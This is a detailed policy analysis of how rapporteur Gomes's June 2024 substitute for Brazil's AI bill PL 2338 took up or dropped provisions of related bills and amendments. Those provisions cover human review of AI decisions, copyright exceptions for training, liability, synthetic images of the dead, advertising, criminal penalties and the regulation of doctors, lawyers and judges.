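Gomes's substitute adopted general aims from the attached bills but few of their specific rules. It left out the main rule of PL 5051/2019, that AI may only assist human decisions, and it reversed the Chamber's position on copyright. It covered the subjects of the narrower bills on images, advertising and the professions but omitted most of their provisions.

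Gomes most often described the substitute's treatment of other proposals with the word *contemplar*, which can mean to include something or merely to take it into account. In the first version of his report, published by Senado Federal, he applied it to whole bills, to the "theme" of a bill and to the "logic" of an amendment. Readers can tell which meaning fits only by checking the substitute's articles. Article numbers below refer to the substitute of 7 June 2024 unless another version is named. Provisions in that draft may not be in the approved bill.

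### The human-decision rule in PL 5051/2019

Most of PL 5051's seven articles set out aims that the other bills share, such as using AI to improve human well-being and reconciling economic development with the value of human work. Article 4 is much stricter, as it requires AI systems always to be auxiliary to human decision-making and makes the system's supervisor liable for any damage. Valentim, the bill's author, proposed the same two rules for AI decision systems in Amendment 17 to PL 872.

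Gomes listed PL 5051 among the bills his text covered, but named Amendment 17 as the one principles-based proposal he had not incorporated. He argued that many systems exist to work without supervision. Some, such as the automatic settings on a digital camera, let ordinary users do things that would otherwise require expertise. Others, such as electrical protection systems, act faster than people can react, and would shut down an overloaded circuit too late if an engineer had to approve it first.

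These examples are a good argument against the word "always", but neither involves a judgment about a person. A narrower rule could have exempted cameras and circuits and still required a human to decide who gets a job or a loan. Gomes instead gave people a right to review.

The difference is clear if a company uses software to screen job applicants:

- **Under PL 5051,** the software could only advise a recruiter, who would make each decision. The system's supervisor would be liable for damage.
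- **Under the June substitute,** the software could reject applicants itself. Article 14 classes recruitment as high-risk, so a rejected applicant could ask for an explanation, contest the result and request human review under article 6.

Article 8 adds that the people supervising a high-risk system should be able to override its results or stop it. The company doesn't have to provide human review if it proves that review would be impossible or take disproportionate effort, but it must then offer another effective way to reconsider the decision. An applicant who never complains might never have a human look at the application.

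In his reply to Amendment 17, Gomes doesn't address the amendment's second rule, on the supervisor's liability. His text leaves liability to existing law, which does not automatically make the supervisor responsible. The text therefore omits both rules in article 4 of PL 5051, although he said it covered the bill.

The approved text kept human supervision tied to risk. It requires supervision of high-risk systems and bans systems that select and attack targets without human intervention, Vilela reported in a summary for the local outlet BSB Capital. The June draft already banned such weapons.

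### What came from the Chamber's bill

The substitute shares some wording with PL 21/2020, the Chamber's bill, that Gomes did not credit to it. Two guidelines for public authorities in article 66 of the substitute repeat article 7 of PL 21/2020 word for word. One promotes trust in AI by spreading information about its ethical use, and the other encourages training for changes in the labour market. A third guideline, on international cooperation, is nearly identical.

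Gomes described the training guideline as his partial acceptance of an amendment by Senator Vanderlan Cardoso, who had asked for federal money for education and research. The guideline's wording is the clearest textual link between the two bills, though it may have reached the substitute through another draft.

Like the Chamber's bill, the June substitute also gives codes of conduct some legal weight. Authorities may treat joining one as a sign of good faith when they set penalties. Gomes presented his emphasis on self-regulation as an innovation that brought the text closer to international practice, although deputies had already approved the idea in 2021.

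Gomes credited PL 21 with decentralised regulation only in the second version of his report, which appears in Senado Federal's *Pauta da 18ª Reunião* (2024). The first version already contained the National System for AI Regulation and Governance (SIA, from its Portuguese initials) and linked it to PL 266, the bill on doctors, lawyers and judges. He therefore added the credit to PL 21 after designing the system.

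The substitute still has much in common with PL 21. Article 42 lets sector regulators make rules, supervise companies and impose penalties within their existing powers. Under article 16, they take precedence on technical questions in their markets and can specify which uses are high-risk. Before changing the high-risk list, regulators must allow public participation and analyse the likely impact, much as PL 21 required.

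But the June text also gives a central authority the power to issue binding general rules. Where no sector regulator exists, that authority has full powers, which would solve the problem that hiring software poses under the Chamber's bill. Data Privacy Brasil (2025) asked, in questions for a legal opinion, how this "residual" role might conflict with the power to set standards for sector regulators.

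The substitute text has no counterpart to the Chamber's principle of subsidiary intervention, a strict test for new AI rules. In June, Cardoso proposed a related idea, that regulation should encourage AI whenever it reduces risks compared with other systems, but Gomes rejected it.

The substitute reverses one of PL 21's eight principles, a copyright exception for training AI that did not exclude commercial products. Article 60 of the June text allows the exception only for research bodies, journalism, museums, archives, libraries and educational institutions, and only for non-commercial purposes. In other cases, copyright owners may prohibit the use of their works. Developers must disclose which protected works they used, and article 63 provides for a regulatory sandbox to deal with payment for commercial uses.

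Gomes listed the copyright rules among those he had kept from PL 2338. These rules contradicted a principle in a bill he described as covered, but he didn't mention the contradiction.

Liability is harder to classify as taken or refused. PL 21, the Chamber's bill, made liability depend on fault by default, with an exception for consumers. Gomes left consumer cases to the Consumer Code and other cases to the Civil Code and special laws, because experience had shown that these worked. Supporters of PL 21 also relied on existing law, but Gomes did not cite them.

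His rules were also more favourable to victims than the Chamber's. The Civil Code already imposes liability without fault for inherently risky activities, and the June text required judges to consider a system's high-risk status when applying that rule. It also let them reverse the burden of proof if the way a system worked made it too hard for the victim to prove the cause of the harm. The approved text still relies on the two codes.

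### The principles and rights in PLs 5691/2019 and 210/2024

PL 5691 proposed a National AI Policy, with general principles, guidelines for government and requirements for AI systems. The substitute has counterparts to its calls for privacy, transparency, safety and respect for human rights, and to its concern for a fair transition at work. PL 5691 also called for AI to be open to public debate and control. The substitute addresses this more practically in article 28, which provides for affected groups to take part in impact assessments where possible.

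The June text leaves out the tax incentives that Valentim's bill, PL 5691, included for companies that invest in research and innovation. It does give AI projects priority in some spending by the national science fund, which resembles the bill's use of sector funds, but Gomes did not credit the bill with this.

PL 5691 also required AI decisions to be traceable, as did Rogério Carvalho's amendment to PL 872. The original PL 2338, in Senado Federal's *Avulso do PL 2338/2023* (2023), included traceability as a principle for assigning responsibility to a person or company. Gomes listed Carvalho's amendment as covered, but his June list of principles no longer included traceability. The closest remaining principle is auditability, which varies with risk. Only high-risk systems must keep automatic records of their operation.

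Gomes classed Marcos do Val's PL 210 as principles-based, although four of its nine articles give people rights or protections and another bans algorithmic discrimination. The substitute has similar rules on discrimination and personal data, but a weaker right to information. PL 210 guaranteed complete information about how a system works, whereas article 6 of the substitute limits explanations to high-risk systems and those with significant legal effects, and protects trade secrets.

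The clearest omission is article 8 of PL 210, which would have let people refuse to use an AI system at any time and choose human service instead. Under the June text, a bank customer would have a right to know they were talking to a chatbot, but no general right to speak to an employee. Gomes's report summarises article 8 but does not explain why he left it out.

### The amendments to PL 872/2021

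PL 872, by Veneziano Vital do Rêgo, has six articles of aims, requirements and guidelines. Its requirements are structured similarly to those in PL 5691. The 17 amendments that senators filed in 2021 were often more specific than the bill. The last column shows how Gomes treated them in the first version of his report.

| Amendments | Proposal | Gomes's treatment |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Study effects on jobs before using AI in public or consumer services | Principles and "logic" covered |
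| 2, 9 | Ban AI for spreading false news | Added to the principles |
| 3, 6, 8, 13, 14 | Objectives, a definition of AI, quality of life, risk monitoring, traceable decisions | Covered |
| 7, 11 | Remove a guarantee of gradual adoption | Covered |
| 15 | Expand employment and income policies | "Logic" covered |
| 16 | Support innovation, preferably by smaller Brazilian firms | Concern addressed |
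| 17 | Keep AI auxiliary to human decisions, with the supervisor liable | Refused |
| 4, 5, 10, 12 | Gradual adoption, inclusion of disabled people, innovation, education for young people and adults | No decision given |

The substitute does deal with some of the subjects in the last row, including accessibility and digital literacy. Gomes said he had left out only Amendment 17, but he also left out Amendment 4, which would have made the adoption of AI by public authorities gradual. The June guidelines contain no such rule.

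**Jobs.** Amendment 1, by Senator Paulo Paim, would have required a study of the effects on employment and proof of a benefit to society before AI was used in public services or services to consumers. Gomes kept the "logic" of the amendment, its concern about jobs, but dropped these obligations. Article 55 of the June text instead tells a council of regulators and the Labour Ministry to develop guidelines for reducing harm to workers and increasing the benefits. A company replacing its call centre with AI would not have to study the job losses first.

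The substitute goes further than Carvalho's amendment in supporting small firms. Carvalho had proposed only a guideline for public authorities. Article 65 requires them to set different criteria for systems from small businesses and startups that help develop Brazil's technology industry, and article 53 gives small businesses and startups priority access to regulatory sandboxes. However, both articles leave out medium-sized firms, which Carvalho had included.

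Senators Weverton and Eduardo Braga proposed banning AI systems used to spread false news. Gomes wrote that he had added this ban to the principles, but article 13, which lists the prohibited systems, does not include it. The first June text made combating disinformation one of the law's foundations. It also required developers of general-purpose AI to reduce the risk of disinformation and made the spread of disinformation a factor in classifying systems as high-risk.

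Gomes softened this language within two weeks. According to Senado Federal, the amendments in the second version concern violations of "information integrity", a term he attributed to international bodies such as the OECD and UNESCO. He also removed the reference to disinformation and hate speech from the foundations in article 2. The June list of high-risk systems included large-scale content recommendation designed to keep users engaged, but the list in the text approved in December did not.

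### Images of the dead, advertising and criminal penalties

Gomes wrote more cautiously about three bills on AI-generated images and sound, saying that his rules on generative AI covered their subject "even if partially".

PL 3592, by Rodrigo Cunha, required consent before anyone used AI to recreate a dead person's image. If the person had not consented while alive, their closest relatives could decide. Commercial uses of the image or voice needed express authorisation from the person or their heirs, and nobody could override a refusal the person had made while alive.

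Article 64 of the June substitute only requires AI systems to respect personality rights under the Civil Code and related laws when they use people's images or voices. It doesn't mention the dead. The Civil Code already lets close relatives go to court to protect a dead person's image, but Cunha's bill would have required companies to get permission first. Without that requirement, a family would have to discover a video before they could object to it. Vilela's summary of the approved bill includes the use of images and voices.

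PL 145, by Chico Rodrigues, would have required advertisers who used manipulated images or voices to get the person's prior consent and to tell consumers clearly about the manipulation. Otherwise the advertisement would count as misleading under the Consumer Code. The bill also set out a procedure for stopping such advertisements.

Gomes's substitute requires an identifier in synthetic content so that others can check its authenticity or origin. This could be a hidden digital mark that software can read but a television viewer can't see. Under Article 19, the identifier doesn't replace other transparency requirements, but the article creates no specific warning for advertisements, so it gives consumers less than Rodrigues proposed.

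PL 146, also by Rodrigues, would have multiplied the penalties for defamation and similar crimes by five when the offender used AI to create or alter images, video or sound. People who spread the false images or video would have faced triple penalties. False identity offences involving AI would have carried one to five years in prison.

Gomes refused to legislate on crime. He rejected a criminal-law amendment by Cardoso, writing that the bill dealt only with civil law and that it was not appropriate to discuss criminal matters "at this moment". He later rejected an amendment by Alessandro Vieira that would have created crimes for producing inauthentic content, with a higher penalty for sexual material involving children.

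Keeping criminal law separate is reasonable, but "civil law" describes the substitute too narrowly. The June text also includes administrative penalties, such as fines of up to R$50 million per violation and the suspension of AI systems. It bans systems that facilitate the creation of child sexual abuse material but leaves crimes to other laws.

The refusal is also hard to reconcile with Gomes's claim to have partly covered PL 146. That bill, which the Senate later detached, consisted entirely of changes to criminal penalties, and he accepted none of them.

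### Doctors, lawyers and judges in PL 266/2024

Gomes made his boldest claim about PL 266, by Vital do Rêgo. He wrote that the SIA had "incorporated and expanded" it. The bill allowed AI to assist three professions, with different safeguards for each:

- **Doctors** would keep their professional autonomy. Using AI without a doctor's supervision would count as illegal medical practice, and the Federal Council of Medicine would regulate its use.
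- **Lawyers** would keep their independence. Someone outside the Brazilian Bar Association could not use AI to perform work reserved for lawyers, and the bill made illegal legal practice a crime. The association's federal council would regulate AI in the profession.
- **Judges** could use AI to help draft rulings, but a ruling drafted this way would be void without judicial review.

As in the SIA, specialist bodies would regulate AI in their own fields. But the June text defines a sector authority as a body of the federal executive, which excludes the Bar Association and the courts' governing council. The Federal Council of Medicine might qualify, depending on whether the executive put it on its list.

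The system was designed mainly around economic regulators. ANPD (2024), the data protection authority that Gomes later named as the system's coordinator, described his April proposal as bringing together sector bodies such as the telecommunications agency and the Central Bank. The system expanded on PL 266 by covering many more sectors, but it did not necessarily give that bill's professional bodies the powers Vital do Rêgo had proposed.

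The June substitute also omits the bill's main safeguards. It does not treat unsupervised medical use of AI as illegal practice, or void a ruling that no judge has reviewed. Instead, it classes medical systems as high-risk when they could seriously endanger patients. Systems that help judges establish facts or apply the law are high-risk when they threaten individual freedoms and the rule of law. Both kinds of high-risk system would be subject to human supervision and other controls.

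Gomes gave no reason for dropping these rules. His objection to PL 5051 would not have justified dropping them, because requiring doctors and judges to supervise AI in their own work would not affect cameras or electrical protection systems.
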